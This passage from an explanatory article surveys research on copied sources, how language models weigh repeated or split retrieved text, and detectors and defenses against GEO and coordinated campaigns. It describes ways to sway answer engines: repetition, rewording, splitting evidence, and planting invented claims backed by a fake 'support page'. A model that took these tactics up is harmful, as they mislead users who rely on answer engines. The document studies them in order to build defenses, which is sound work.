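| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because Source 3 in effect votes three times. To find the copying, the researchers calculate the odds that two sources depend on each other:

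odds of dependence = α/(1 − α) × (c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c)^t × (cn/ε + 1 − c)^f × (1 − c)^d

For a test on online bookshops, the researchers set the probability that two sources are dependent, before looking at the data, to 0.2. They assumed that a copier copies any given value with probability 0.8, that an independent source has an error rate of 0.2, and that there are 100 possible wrong answers. With those settings, each shared true value multiplies the odds of dependence by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5. Two shops that agree on three correct entries have a 30% probability of dependence. If one of the three shared entries is wrong, the probability is over 99%.

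The formula requires knowing which values are true, but that is what the researchers want to find out, so they estimate truth and dependence in turn.

1. Estimate the probability of dependence for every pair of sources, at first without assuming which values are true.
2. Count the votes for each answer. The first source to give an answer counts as one vote. Each later source with the same answer counts only as much as the probability that it did not copy, found by multiplying 1 − cP for every source already counted, where P is the probability that the pair is dependent.
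3. Accept the answer with the most votes.
4. Recalculate the dependence using the accepted answers, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

For Halevy, "Washington" receives about 1.25 votes from Sources 3, 4 and 5, while "Google" receives 1.85 from Sources 1 and 2. The algorithm now gives the right answer for every researcher except Carey, for whom "BEA" still wins with 1.25 votes against 1 for each rival. A fuller version also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate elsewhere, so Source 1 gains weight over several rounds until its answer for Carey wins.

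The bookshop test had 24,364 listings from 877 shops, and the researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote identified the authors correctly for 71% of the books. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%. A version that did both and also recognized similar author lists reached 89%. In some simulations, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copying did worse than a simple vote, because the copies made a wrong source look accurate.

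The method assumes that each question has one true answer, that an independent source is more likely to give it than any particular wrong answer, and that wrong answers are about equally common. A popular misconception breaks the last assumption, because people can pick up the same wrong answer separately. The method also fits opinions poorly, because "Monitor B is the best" isn't true or false in the way it requires. But a similar idea applies to prose when pages share an odd detail. For example, articles that all call one bicycle maker the king of "one king and four queens" probably have a common origin.

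Manipulators can also exploit the assumptions. In simulations with 25 other sources, even 1,000 exact copies of one dishonest source could not falsify a single value. Six dishonest sources were enough when each copied about half of its values and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the source being copied was accurate about everything else and the others copied 80% of its values. A campaign could imitate this by filling its websites with correct and varied material around one false claim. Falsifying five values at once took more than 700 sources when they copied 80% of their values, but 100 or fewer could falsify 50 values when they copied half.

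### Scoring a source by its facts

Google researchers extended this work to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). Their score estimates how often a page's factual statements are correct and, unlike TrustRank, does not depend on who links to the page. The main obstacle was that the software reading the pages made far more errors than the pages contained, which could make an accurate page look wrong. The algorithm therefore estimates both kinds of error together.

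1. Sixteen programs extract simple facts from web pages, in the form "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. The algorithm estimates which facts each page really states, given how often each program misses or invents facts.
3. It calculates the probability of each possible answer to a question, giving more weight to pages that it considers accurate. By default, every page starts with an accuracy of 0.8.
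4. It sets each page's accuracy to the average probability that the page's facts are true, and updates the reliability of the programs.
5. It repeats the process from the second step.

In one worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA, two give it as Kenya and two give none. The five programs made so many errors that their raw output contained 12 entries for each country. Once the algorithm has identified each page's answer, it multiplies the pages' evidence much as in the example of the four reports. If every page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the weight of its answer by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. The weight is therefore 15⁴ = 50,625 for the USA and 15² = 225 for Kenya, which gives the USA a probability of 99.5%.

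That multiplication assumes the sources are independent. If three more pages copied the claim about Kenya, its weight would rise to 15⁵ = 759,375 and its probability to about 94%. Later rounds might then lower the accuracy of the pages that were right. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues knew of the earlier work on copying but described applying it to billions of web sources as an open problem.

Researchers scored 119 million pages for accuracy and found almost no relation between those scores and PageRank, Google's score based on the links to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also inspected 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Accuracy scores can therefore help identify reliable publishers that few people link to.

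Some sites scored high because of trivial facts. One Hindi film site, for example, gave the language of each film as Hindi. A manufacturer could likewise score high by listing its monitors' dimensions correctly, but that would be little evidence that its recommendations were fair.

### What language models do with repetition

When a language model reads several retrieved pages, no separate step calculates how strongly their agreement supports a claim. Researchers therefore have to infer from changes in the model's answers how it weighs the pages.

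Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or product, each labeled with an invented source. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much adding the source labels changed the model's probabilities.

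Overall, the models ranked government bodies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of the sources. The researchers set a government source against social media in three ways and measured how far each moved the models from their original preference.

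| How the social media claim appeared | Average change, in percentage points | What the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 | Government |

In the last two rows, two users supported the claim, but the models changed sides only when the text appeared twice. Showing one user's table twice added no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as showing tables from two users. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly to the number of people behind it.

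Instructions to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was set against an unattributed claim, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. It also worked for kinds of sources not included in the training. The repeated tables were identical, and the researchers acknowledge that simple software could have removed them. It is therefore unclear how well the training would work on real pages that repeat a claim in different words.

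*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models using real web text and paraphrases. The models received documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" The documents were either distinct or rewordings of a single document. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

| Model | Distinct documents | Rewordings of one document |
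|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When Gemini changed its answer, it took an average of 2.24 rewordings, compared with 1.44 distinct documents. An OpenAI model wrote the rewordings, while the distinct documents kept their original wording, so clearer writing may explain some of the rewordings' advantage. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen a document on each side. An engine could therefore reduce this effect by deliberately retrieving pages that disagree.

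When asked which source mattered, Llama correctly identified the most influential document, the one whose removal would change its answer most, in only 26% of cases. A user who asks an engine whether repetition influenced its answer therefore cannot rely on the reply.

The way software divides text can affect how much that text influences a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small open models 160 words of evidence from one source, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. The words and their order stayed the same, but splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9.13 to 31.79 points. Some of the change came from the extra headings and labels around each record. When the researchers kept those constant, every effect kept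 its direction, but the largest was 13.33 points. An engine that cuts long pages into passages may therefore give a publisher extra weight for writing longer pages.

In another of their experiments, which resembled a marketing campaign, four differently styled texts restated the same three facts about a fictional product. Presenting the texts as four records raised their influence by 9.66 to 27.44 points in three of the models but lowered it by 4.44 in the fourth, Mistral-7B. The order of the sources also made a large difference. Repetition therefore doesn't reliably increase influence in every model, and we cannot predict how one model will respond from another's results.

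Liu, Zhou and Wang propose grouping records by origin before the model reads them. Software would remove copies within each group, keep any distinct facts, and limit the whole group to one contribution. This requires reliable information about where each record's content came from. They prove that text alone is enough only if no two possible histories could produce the same text with different origins. Suppose two pages each report that Monitor B was off by 3 mmHg in a test of 40 people. Two laboratories may have obtained the same result, or one page may have copied the other. If the pages would read the same in both cases, no analysis of their wording can show which happened. Similar wording can still make copying likely, but certainty requires evidence outside the text, such as test records or common ownership.

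In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared grouping with other remedies for AI agents that explore linked records. In their experiments, an agent might reach one study by five routes, such as its results, its conclusion and a table entry, or reach five separate studies by one route each. With Qwen3-4B, labeling each study's origin and telling the model to count origins left accuracy at about 42%. Grouping the routes to each study beforehand raised it to 83%. Special training raised it to 87%, but the trained model stopped exploring sooner and found fewer of the available studies. On real scientific claims, the training lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

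Larger models may be harder to sway with repetition. Naphade compared ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally changed their answers less in response to retrieved documents. This isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment, because a model that sticks to its first answer resists good new evidence as well as repeated falsehoods.

Evidence about commercial models is thin. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more easily moved by rewordings than by distinct documents. GPT-5-mini distinguished one repeated study from several separate ones when it only had to read the evidence. Its stated probability that a claim was true fell from 76% to 72% when one study appeared by five routes, and rose to 80% with five separate studies. But when a second study contradicted the first, repeating the supporting one raised the probability by about 5 points, although the final verdict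 stayed the same. Neither was its company's strongest model, so these experiments don't show how the strongest current models treat repetition. Companies can also remove duplicates before the model reads anything, which tests of the model alone would not show.

### What credibility rankings cost

If an engine can't count sources safely, it might rely on the most credible ones instead. This often helps, since a health regulator usually knows more about blood-pressure monitors than an anonymous account does. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but warn that companies can capture or lobby them. They also say institutions often reproduce social inequalities, so a person from a marginalized group may sometimes be more credible than the official account. A fixed ranking that favored institutions would give that person less weight in cases where the institution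 was wrong.

The right ranking of sources also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always put newspapers above individuals would have reversed that judgment.

How often other sources copy a source is a poor guide to its accuracy. When Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava took a majority vote among the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most, the result named the right authors for 58% of the books, compared with 71% when they included every shop. The most-copied shops were large, but many of their listings were wrong.

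New publishers have no record to judge. TrustRank gives a new site no trust until a trusted site links to it. Knowledge-Based Trust starts every page at the same accuracy and adjusts it as facts accumulate. This helps honest newcomers, but any starting weight that does so also helps a spammer who opens a new site every week.

Scoring sources by agreement can also lower the score of a source that is right before the others. Suppose a regulator publishes a wrong cuff size and ten websites repeat it, while one small laboratory publishes the correct size. An algorithm that didn't detect the copying would accept the regulator's figure and lower its estimate of the laboratory's accuracy. It would then give less weight to the laboratory's other findings, including any that could have exposed the mistake.

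A ranking of sources also doesn't account for how surprising each statement is. A manufacturer will call its monitor accurate whether or not it is, so its praise is weak evidence, however respected the company. If it admits that the monitor reads 10 mmHg too high, that is strong evidence, because the company would have little reason to publish the admission if it were false.

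## Detecting coordinated content and what errors cost

An AI answer engine has to detect copied pages before it can count them only once, and hidden campaigns before it can give them less weight. Software can look for optimized text, accounts that act together, or false claims, but a page can have any one of these without the others. The secretly paid nurse's review is accurate and may never have been optimized, while a hospital might optimize every page on its site and put its name on each one.

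| What the detector looks for | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized text | The text of one page | A score for how likely it is that someone rewrote the page to attract AI citations | Whether the page is true, useful or open about its sponsor |
| Coordinated accounts | Posting times, wording and links from many accounts | Groups of accounts that behave unusually alike | Why they behave alike, and whether they conceal anything |
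| False claims | A claim and reference material to check it against | A verdict that the material supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it | Who is behind the claim, and whether the reference material is right |

A claim checker misses manipulation that uses only true statements, and its results also depend on its reference material. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a publisher that added invented claims to a page and created a separate "support page" to back them up. When the checker relied on the support page, a substantial share of the invented claims passed.

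### Optimized text

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for optimized text and a set of 3,200 pages to train and test it. The researchers started with 400 human-written pages from before October 2022, which predate both ChatGPT and the term GEO. Language models polished the grammar of each page and, separately, wrote a new article from a summary of it. The originals, polished versions and new articles make up the 1,200 pages that count as unoptimized. The researchers then applied eight kinds of optimization to the human-written and AI-written pages to produce 2,000 optimized ones.

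Existing detectors often mistook AI writing for optimization. Judging by its error rates, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 97 of the 120 AI-written test pages that nobody had optimized. General-purpose models missed some kinds of optimization. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 99% of the pages that contained preference manipulation attacks, but only 4% of those that people had optimized by hand.

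Chu and colleagues addressed this by training on pairs of pages. Their detector gives each page x a score z(x), which is higher if the page looks optimized. Besides penalizing wrong labels, the training penalizes the detector by these amounts:

- for an original and its optimized version, max(0, 2 − z(optimized) + z(original))
- for an original and its polished version, |z(polished) − z(original)|

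The first penalty is zero when optimization raises the score by at least 2, and the second is zero if polishing leaves the score unchanged. Both pages in a pair come from the same original author, so the detector cannot reduce these penalties by recognizing that author.

The detector was right on 93.1% of 962 test pages about questions that were not in the training set, compared with 83.9% for the same model without the paired training. The published figures imply that it caught 552 of the 602 optimized pages and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 360. Fourteen of those 16 were AI-written. It wrongly flagged about 12% of the unoptimized pages written by AI but less than 1% of those written by people, including the polished ones. A small clinic that has AI write up its notes is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a magazine with staff writers.

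Chu and colleagues then ran the detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898, or 8.9%. Nobody knows which of these pages were optimized, but the benchmark's error rates allow a rough estimate. On the benchmark, the detector flagged 91.7% of optimized pages and 4.4% of others. If those rates hold for the live pages, about 5% of them were optimized ((8.9 − 4.4)/(91.7 − 4.4) ≈ 0.05), and nearly half of the flags were wrong.

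The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Some of that increase could come from the spread of AI writing, which the detector wrongly flags more often. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable date. Flags were also more common on commercial sites. The detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 English Wikipedia pages.

Chu and colleagues warn that GEO is not inherently malicious and that a flag does not mean a page is false or harmful. They intend the detector for transparency and risk analysis, and advise against using it to block pages automatically. A seller who rewrote a confusing product description could easily have produced one of the 11 flagged Amazon pages.

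### Demoting every rewritten page

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) use detection to change what the engine cites. Their system, GEO Defender, works at two stages.

1. **Choosing the pages.** A reranker orders ten candidate pages and passes the best five to the language model. The researchers trained a small add-on to rank a page's original version above its optimized version, and to rank another relevant page above the optimized version too. A further training term keeps the add-on from favoring one ordinary page over another.
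2. **Writing the answer.** The language model receives a list of written lessons about which sources to trust. Another model compiled the list by comparing answers that had relied on an optimized page with answers that had avoided it. The lessons tell the model to use a page normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. Some describe signs of an honest page, so that the model does not reject too much.

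The system needed only 36 training examples. The researchers tested it on 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one they had rewritten using one of seven GEO methods. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. The table gives averages for five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its last column compares how many citations ordinary pages received with how many they received when no page had been optimized.

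| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Citations to ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Telling the model to be wary | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

Warning models about pages that seemed designed to manipulate them did little to prevent attacks. The warning worked best with GPT-5.5, where successful attacks fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, but citations to ordinary pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model becoming more reluctant to cite anything. The filter for unusual wording flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages (15 of 616) and 4.5% of the ordinary ones (252 of 5,544).

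GEO Defender also worked against four rewriting methods that were not used in its training. A language model compared the answers produced with GEO Defender to those produced when no page had been optimized, and rated them about equally good.

However, the labels in this experiment do not separate improvement from manipulation. Li and colleagues define an attack as the malicious use of GEO, but they label every optimized rewrite an attack, even though they say the rewriting leaves the facts unchanged. The training data includes no pages rewritten to help readers. If the shop moves the cuff sizes to the top of its page and writes a clearer title, a reranker trained this way may rank the older, less helpful version higher.

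The measure of success has the same problem, because the 94.12% covers only the nine ordinary pages. The system's score does not fall when it suppresses a rewritten page that deserved a citation. The results also do not show how often the models cited these pages before the rewriting. Five of the ten candidates always reach the language model, and without a defense the rewritten page was one of them 56% of the time. If an engine would have cited the original version in 40% of its answers, a defense that only canceled the effect of the rewriting would return the page to 40%. Reducing it to 6% penalizes the publisher for editing the page.

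### From shared habits to a network of accounts

A text detector can judge one page at a time, but software has to compare many accounts to detect coordination. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure for this.

1. Choose something that the accounts in a campaign might share, such as links, phrases or posting times. Set aside accounts with too few posts to compare.
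2. Record which accounts used which links, phrases or times. Give less weight to common ones, since thousands of unconnected people may link to the same news story.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and connect the accounts in a network with the similarity as the strength of each connection.
4. Remove the weak connections. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through others, form a suspected group.

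Suppose account A links to pages 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B to pages 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C to pages 1, 6, 7 and 8. A and B share three of the five pages that either links to, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.60. C shares one of seven pages with each of the others, so those similarities are about 0.14. If the investigator keeps only connections of at least 0.50, A and B form a group that excludes C. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) compares such methods and includes a stricter version that connects two accounts only if they share the same link within a limited time.

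Researchers can detect coordination from posting times instead of links. Pacheco and colleagues did this to find groups that were talking up the price of cryptocurrencies. They recorded the 30-minute intervals in which each account posted, ignored accounts with fewer than eight messages, and kept only the most similar 0.5% of connections between accounts.

For text, the researchers looked for accounts that had used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. On one day shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, they found 32 groups. The largest had 404 accounts, whose owners had let an app called Backfire Trump post messages for them in favor of stricter gun control. One of the smallest was a pair of accounts advertising an online casino. All of these accounts were coordinated by this measure, but the network alone provides no basis for treating the gun-control supporters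 differently from the casino's promoters.

Pacheco and colleagues say that their method does not show the intent behind coordination or whether it is authentic. It can also connect people who never coordinated. Fans of a football team may post the same clip within minutes of a goal. If a regulator recalls a blood-pressure monitor, hundreds of patients may use a news site's share button to post the notice within an hour, in identical words. The similar timing, text and links would suggest a campaign, although nobody had organized one.

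Activists who do organize are even easier to flag. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) identifies highly coordinated groups in the 2019 UK election. One was protesting a change in the state pension age that affected about four million women born in the 1950s. An earlier analysis of the same election, *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), measures how strongly each group coordinated instead of sorting accounts into two classes. This is more informative, but a company acting on the result still has to decide how much coordination to allow.

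For this reason, legitimate groups are the best test of a detector. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a detector to distinguish ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, academics and a random set of users. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of campaign activity caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 was 0.98 on later activity by campaigns the detector had trained on, but 0.71 on new campaigns and communities, mainly because false alarms increased. A company looking for campaigns that nobody has exposed yet is in the second situation.

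Someone can also cause a false alarm on purpose. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) points out that others can make an account look coordinated by building a network around it. A manufacturer might have fake accounts copy every post by a patient who criticizes its monitor. The paper therefore advises against fully automated detection and recommends that people be able to correct mistakes.

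Most of this research uses social media accounts, but similar methods can work on publishing platforms. Tang and colleagues traced the commercial network they studied on such platforms partly through shared titles and posting dates. An answer engine that keeps only the text of each page would have much less to compare, and text alone is not always enough to establish whether two pages have a common origin.

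### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 2% of the pages an engine retrieves, or 200 of every 10,000, belong to hidden campaigns. A detector that catches 92% of those pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is close to how the GEO-Flag detector performed on its own task, would flag 184 campaign pages and 490 others. Only 27% of its flags would be right. Most flags from the broad detector of sponsored answers were also wrong.

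In general, if p is the share of pages that belong to campaigns, t the share of those pages that the detector catches and f the share of other pages that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

| Campaign pages among 10,000 | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 184 | 490 | 27% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 920 | 450 | 67% |
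| 5,000 (50%) | 4,600 | 250 | 95% |

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many positive cases. In the GEO-Flag test, 63% of the pages were optimized, which helped make 97% of the flags correct. On the web, the share of correct flags would be much lower for questions that no campaign is targeting.

For 90% of its flags to be correct when only 2% of pages belong to campaigns, the detector would have to cut the share of non-campaign pages it flags from 5% to about 0.2%. A stricter threshold can do this, but it would also make the detector miss more campaign pages, just as the narrow detector missed most sponsored answers.

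Requiring two kinds of evidence is often better. Suppose the engine acts only if a text detector and a timing detector both flag a page, and each has the original error rates. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag 85% of campaign pages and 0.25% of other pages, so about 87% of the pages flagged by both will be campaign pages. But their errors may well be related. The patients who used a share button to pass on the recall notice would trigger both detectors, because their posts had the same wording and appeared at about the same time.

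How accurate the flags need to be depends on what the engine does with them. In the 2% example, removing every flagged page excludes 2.7 honest pages for each campaign page. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of excluding a campaign page is at least 2.7 times the harm of losing an honest one. That might be true if the campaign recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but is less likely if it exaggerates the comfort of a cuff. A milder response, such as lowering a page's score, does less damage when a flag is wrong, although even a small reduction can push a page below the cutoff.

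### Why the best penalty can be zero

Clear structure, statistics and citations appear on pages that someone has gamed, but also on good pages. Xu, Guo and Xiong study what this overlap does to an engine's best policy. In their model, a publisher rewrites its pages to gain citations, the engine adjusts its defense, and both repeat this over several rounds. Each page has a quality q, which is its usefulness to readers, and a level m of the features that manipulators add. The engine scores it as

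v = βq − αm + b

Here β is the weight on quality, α is the penalty on the marks of manipulation and b covers everything else. A page's share of the citations is e^v divided by the sum of e^v for all the pages. Xu and colleagues show that, when the penalty is small enough for their approximation to hold, the engine's best choice is

α* = max(0, (B − μβρσ_qσ_m) / (Q + γ))

- B is how quickly the publisher's pages lose visibility as the engine starts to penalize them.
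- ρ is the correlation between quality and the marks of manipulation, and σ_q and σ_m measure how much each varies between pages.
- μ is how much the engine cares about wrongly penalizing good pages.
- Q describes how the effect on visibility changes as the penalty grows, and γ is the cost of a strong defense.

Suppose B is 0.4, Q + γ is 0.5, and μ, β, σ_q and σ_m are all 1. If the marks of manipulation are unrelated to quality, ρ is 0 and the best penalty is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The best penalty falls to 0.4 when ρ is 0.2, and to zero once ρ reaches 0.4. At that point, penalizing pages for their statistics and citations suppresses so much good content that the engine does better by ignoring those features.

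The formula depends on the assumption that any visibility the publisher's pages gain counts against the engine, apart from the allowance for wrongly penalized quality. This assumption fits a manipulator better than a publisher whose pages deserve to be cited.

### A reward for checkable facts

A penalty gives publishers a reason to hide the marks of manipulation, but no reason to improve their pages. Xu and colleagues therefore propose adding a reward. The engine compares a rewritten page with its earlier version and counts the facts that the earlier version supports and the new one makes easier to find. If there are n such facts, the page earns

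credit = λ · min(c_max, c · n)

where c is the credit per fact, c_max is a cap and λ sets the strength of the reward. The engine subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score and moves less suspicious pages higher, without removing any. In one example, a page about earbuds earns credit for making their battery life, weight and sweat resistance easier to find. It earns none for adding the phrase "expert-recommended", which makes it look more suspicious.

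The researchers simulated five rounds of rewriting and defense with three sets of questions and three small language models. For each defense, they report how much it reduced the rewritten pages' visibility, how the resulting visibility compared with the level before any rewriting, and the sum of these two figures, called Net. The table gives the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in percentage points.

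| Defense | Reduction in visibility | Change from before rewriting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Filtering GEO phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward for checkable facts | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

The reward had the highest Net in all nine combinations of questions and models, by an average of 12.1 points over the best alternative. But Net is a poor measure of how well a defense works. If g₀ is the pages' visibility before rewriting, g_a their visibility after rewriting with no defense and g_d their visibility with the defense, then the sum simplifies to

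Net = (g_d/g₀) × (1 − g₀/g_a)

If rewriting gains the publisher nothing, g_a equals g₀ and Net is zero whatever the defense does. Based on the figures in the table, if there had been no defense, rewriting would have raised visibility by about 19% in the simulation with the reward and about 1% in the simulation with the warning. Much of the reward's advantage therefore comes from more successful rewriting, which is not necessarily good for users.

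Ratings of the pages and answers are more direct evidence, and they show a smaller benefit. On a 0-to-1 scale, a language model rated the rewritten pages an average of 0.760 with the reward and between 0.724 and 0.741 with the other defenses. The answers averaged 0.520 with the reward and between 0.506 and 0.515 without it.

The reward may also discourage made-up claims. In one case, a page comparing two video games had acquired four to six unsupported claims after five rounds with the warning, including "over 100 unique dinosaurs", but had only one with the reward. The publisher in this simulation used AutoGEO, one of the seven rewriting methods in the GEO Defender tests. The assumption in those tests that rewriting leaves the facts unchanged may therefore fail when a publisher rewrites a page repeatedly.

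Xu and colleagues prove that a small reward makes answers more useful under three assumptions: checkable facts are unrelated to signs of manipulation, users benefit from more checkable facts, and adding these facts doesn't make other edits harder or easier. Their data fit the first assumption, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.1. When they told the simulated publisher exactly how the reward worked, Net fell but stayed well above the result for the warning.

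A more serious limitation is that the engine compares each page with its earlier version but doesn't check whether its claims are true. If the old page contained a false accuracy figure, the publisher can earn credit by making it more prominent. A new page has no earlier version, so it earns no credit.

The same rule can work against real improvements. If the shop tests a monitor on 40 people and adds the result, the old page does not support the new figure, so the shop earns no credit and the engine may treat the figure as an unsupported claim. A scientist who corrects an old error about cuff sizes would have the same problem. The reward encourages publishers to present existing facts more clearly but gives them no reason to find new ones. To credit the shop's test, an engine would need evidence from a source the shop does not control, such as the laboratory that ran it. Xu and colleagues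 leave such outside checks to future work.

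## Should AI companies discount coordinated campaigns?

A company that can detect coordinated pages still has to decide what to do about them. One option is to discount them, which means giving them less weight in an answer without removing them. People who want AI companies to discount campaigns may have any of three policies in mind:

- counting copies once, so that pages repeating the same evidence count as one source for that evidence
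- giving less weight to content whose author hides a sponsor
- giving less weight to content because it belongs to a campaign, even if it is true and signed

These policies affect different pages, as four invented cases show.

| Content | Counting copies once | Discounting hidden sponsors | Discounting campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty websites carry one test by a manufacturer, and all of them name it | Counts as one test | No change | Less weight |
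| A nurse reviews a monitor and hides that its manufacturer paid her | No change | Less weight | No change |
| An advocacy group signs a hundred articles that rely on the same five studies | Counts as five studies | No change | Less weight |
| Four laboratories test a monitor separately and agree to publish on the same day | No change | No change | Less weight |

### Counting copies once

Counting copies once is the easiest approach to defend, because it doesn't require judging anyone's motives. If fifty hospitals reprint a health agency's leaflet, the engine can still treat the agency as an expert source, but it counts the leaflet as one expert opinion instead of fifty.

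Tang and colleagues recommend this policy to companies that run AI assistants, and suggest merging near-identical titles and copies on different sites before the model writes its answer. But in the Chinese commercial network they studied, only 14% of the promotional articles whose titles they compared had a near-identical title on another account. The 1,185 articles naming the bicycle maker had 716 different titles. An engine that merged only identical titles could still count 716 sources for one company's message, so it would also have to identify which accounts work together.

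How an engine should count copies depends on the user's question. Suppose a charity drafts a letter arguing that a monitor's design makes it fail in cold weather, and 500 patients sign and post it. If a user asks whether the argument is sound, the engine should treat the 500 copies as one argument. But if the user asks how many patients are unhappy with the monitor, the engine should count each copy separately, because the signatures are the evidence.

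Mistakes under this policy do limited harm. If the engine wrongly counts two separate tests as one, the answer understates the evidence by one test, but it can still cite both pages.

### Discounting hidden sponsors

There are two reasons to discount a page with a hidden sponsor. One is accuracy, since readers would trust the nurse's review less if they knew about the payment. The other is to deter hidden sponsorship. Wen and colleagues want engines to downrank or exclude sources that engage in undisclosed influence, as search engines do with spam, and to use reputation scores to reward transparent publishers.

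Deterrence requires a larger discount than accuracy does. Suppose an engine gives an independent review a weight of 1 and an openly sponsored one a weight of 0.6. If it also gives 0.6 to a hidden sponsor's review that it catches, hiding the payment costs the sponsor nothing. The review gets a weight of 1 if the engine misses it and 0.6 if the engine catches it. More generally, if the engine catches a share d of such reviews and gives them weight x, a hidden sponsor's review gets an average weight of

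(1 − d) × 1 + d × x

Suppose an engine gives a sponsored page a weight of 0.6 if the sponsor discloses its role, 1 if the sponsor hides it and isn't caught, and x if the sponsor hides it and is caught. Disclosure is at least as good for the sponsor only if the average weight from hiding is no more than 0.6. If the engine catches half of the hidden sponsors, x can be at most 0.2. If it catches fewer than 40%, even setting x to zero won't make disclosure as good as hiding, and the company would have to catch more of them or also penalize the account's other pages. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever detection is unreliable.

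A weight of 0.2 is less than the review deserves as evidence, so users lose some accurate information for the sake of deterrence. The lower weight also makes a false accusation more harmful. The company should therefore have good evidence of a hidden payment before it applies the larger discount, and promotional language alone is not enough.

The discount should apply to the articles and the accounts that published them, but not automatically to the brand they praise. Tang and colleagues point out that a brand may buy distribution without knowing how its agency carries it out. Penalizing brands would also let competitors sabotage one another, as penalties for paid links do.

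Some people have good reasons for secrecy. This policy does not affect a patient who writes under a pseudonym, but a human rights group whose donors would face arrest if named is a harder case, because the donors do fund its work and readers might want to know that. An engine could give less weight to the group's opinions while still using any documents or photographs that others can check.

### Discounting campaigns as such

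After an engine counts copies only once and discounts material with hidden sponsors, the rest of a campaign is separate evidence from people who are open about who they are. Two problems can still arise, but neither requires the engine to discount evidence because it came from a campaign.

The organizer may publish only favorable evidence. An engine should be cautious about that because the organizer has an interest in the result. It should be equally cautious about a manufacturer working alone, but not about four laboratories with no stake in the result merely because they agreed on a date.

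A campaign may also crowd out other sources. If an advocacy group publishes a hundred articles and the model reads only ten, all from that group, the answer will miss everyone else's evidence. The company can prevent this by limiting how many of the ten may come from one organization, while giving full weight to the articles that remain.

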